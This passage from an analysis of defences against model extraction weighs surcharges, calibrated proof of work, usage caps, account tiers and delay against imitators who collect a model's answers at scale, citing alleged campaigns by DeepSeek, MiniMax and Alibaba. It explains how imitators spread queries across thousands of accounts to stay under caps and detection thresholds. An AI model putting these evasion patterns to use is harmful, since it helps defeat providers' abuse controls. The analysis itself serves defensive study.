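dollars of surcharge on honest customers. With the revenue and campaign figures above, a detector that flags 90% of imitators' spending and 1% of everyone else's would charge honest customers about $11 for each dollar it charges imitators. That is some 90 times better than a general increase but still a bad trade. To bring the ratio down to one, the provider would have to flag less than 0.1% of honest spending.

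The agencies' advice shows why such accuracy is hard to achieve. They suggest that providers look for subscriptions with unusually high use, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. But a developer who uses a full weekly allowance also has unusually high use, and a start-up processing all its old records at once can look like the new accounts they describe. SecureWorld warns that such rules can mistake a large business customer or a benchmarking project for an imitator.

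Before chatbots were common, *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic and colleagues, 2022) proposed making suspicious users do more computing instead of charging them more money. A customer's computer had to solve a puzzle, which took effort to solve but almost none to check, before it could read the model's answer. The system measured how much information each customer's queries revealed about the model and made the puzzles harder as that amount grew. An imitator's computing effort rose by a factor of up to 100, while a regular user's at most doubled.

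Calibrated proof of work, which makes suspected imitators solve harder computing puzzles than regular users before each answer, was designed for classifiers. Their answers cost very little, and the numbers don't carry over well to language models. If an hour on one processor core costs an assumed 5 cents, a puzzle has to take four core-hours to double the price of a 20-cent exchange. Even if regular users' puzzles were 50 times easier, each request would still need about five minutes of computing, which is far too slow for a chatbot or a coding agent. Setting the right difficulty also gets harder when the imitator spreads its queries across thousands of accounts, because each account reveals little.

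For a customer who pays its own bills, a surcharge raises costs just as proof of work does, without wasting electricity. Proof of work is better only against fraud, because a buyer can put a surcharge on a stolen card but has to solve the puzzle on a real machine. A delay has a similar advantage and costs the provider nothing.

### Whether limits are still worth having

Limits can help the provider even though they don't raise the price of a token. By keeping each account small, they force a large buyer to use many, and every extra account is another chance of discovery. If the provider notices each account with probability $p$, independently of the others, it notices at least one of $a$ accounts with probability

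$$1 - (1-p)^a$$

If the chance $p$ of detecting any one account is one in a thousand, the chance of detecting at least one of 3,500 is 97%. One discovery can expose the rest if the accounts have something in common. Anthropic says that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek in February shared payment methods and showed the same patterns and timing. It also says that it now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organization before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one.

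Entry tiers also make bans more effective. A replacement account may start with a $500 monthly cap even if the banned account could spend $200,000. At 9 cents an exchange, sustaining Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day for a month would take more than 16,000 Start-tier accounts but only 41 Scale-tier accounts. A provider that promotes accounts slowly can therefore make a large campaign much harder to rebuild after a ban. Slow promotion has this effect only on API accounts that the reseller opens itself.

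Delay also matters because answers from a leading model lose value as newer models appear. If their value falls as fast as the price of a fixed level of AI ability, which drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI, the answers would lose 12% to 17% of their value during a 30-day wait. They would lose 54% to 67% over the 174 days that one Start account would need for 100 billion tokens. MiniMax seems to have wanted answers from the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

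Usage caps affect an honest company with one account more directly than a reseller with thousands, which can spread the same work thinly enough never to reach a cap. If the company is in Anthropic's Start tier and needs $100 of tokens a day, it reaches its cap after five days, and its service stops until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. It has to apply for an increase, which it can do once it is using half its allowance, and explaining its business should be easier for it than for an imitator.

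Providers have been loosening their rate limits, which suggests that they value heavy users' business more than the protection the limits provide. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the entry limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). The entry limit for Astra is now a million. Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens a minute in September 2025, and its Start tier now allows the same for Opus 5.5. One account would have needed 93 days to collect 4 billion tokens under OpenAI's old entry limit, but would need less than three days under the limit for Astra. That leaves the monthly spending cap as the only serious obstacle for a new account.
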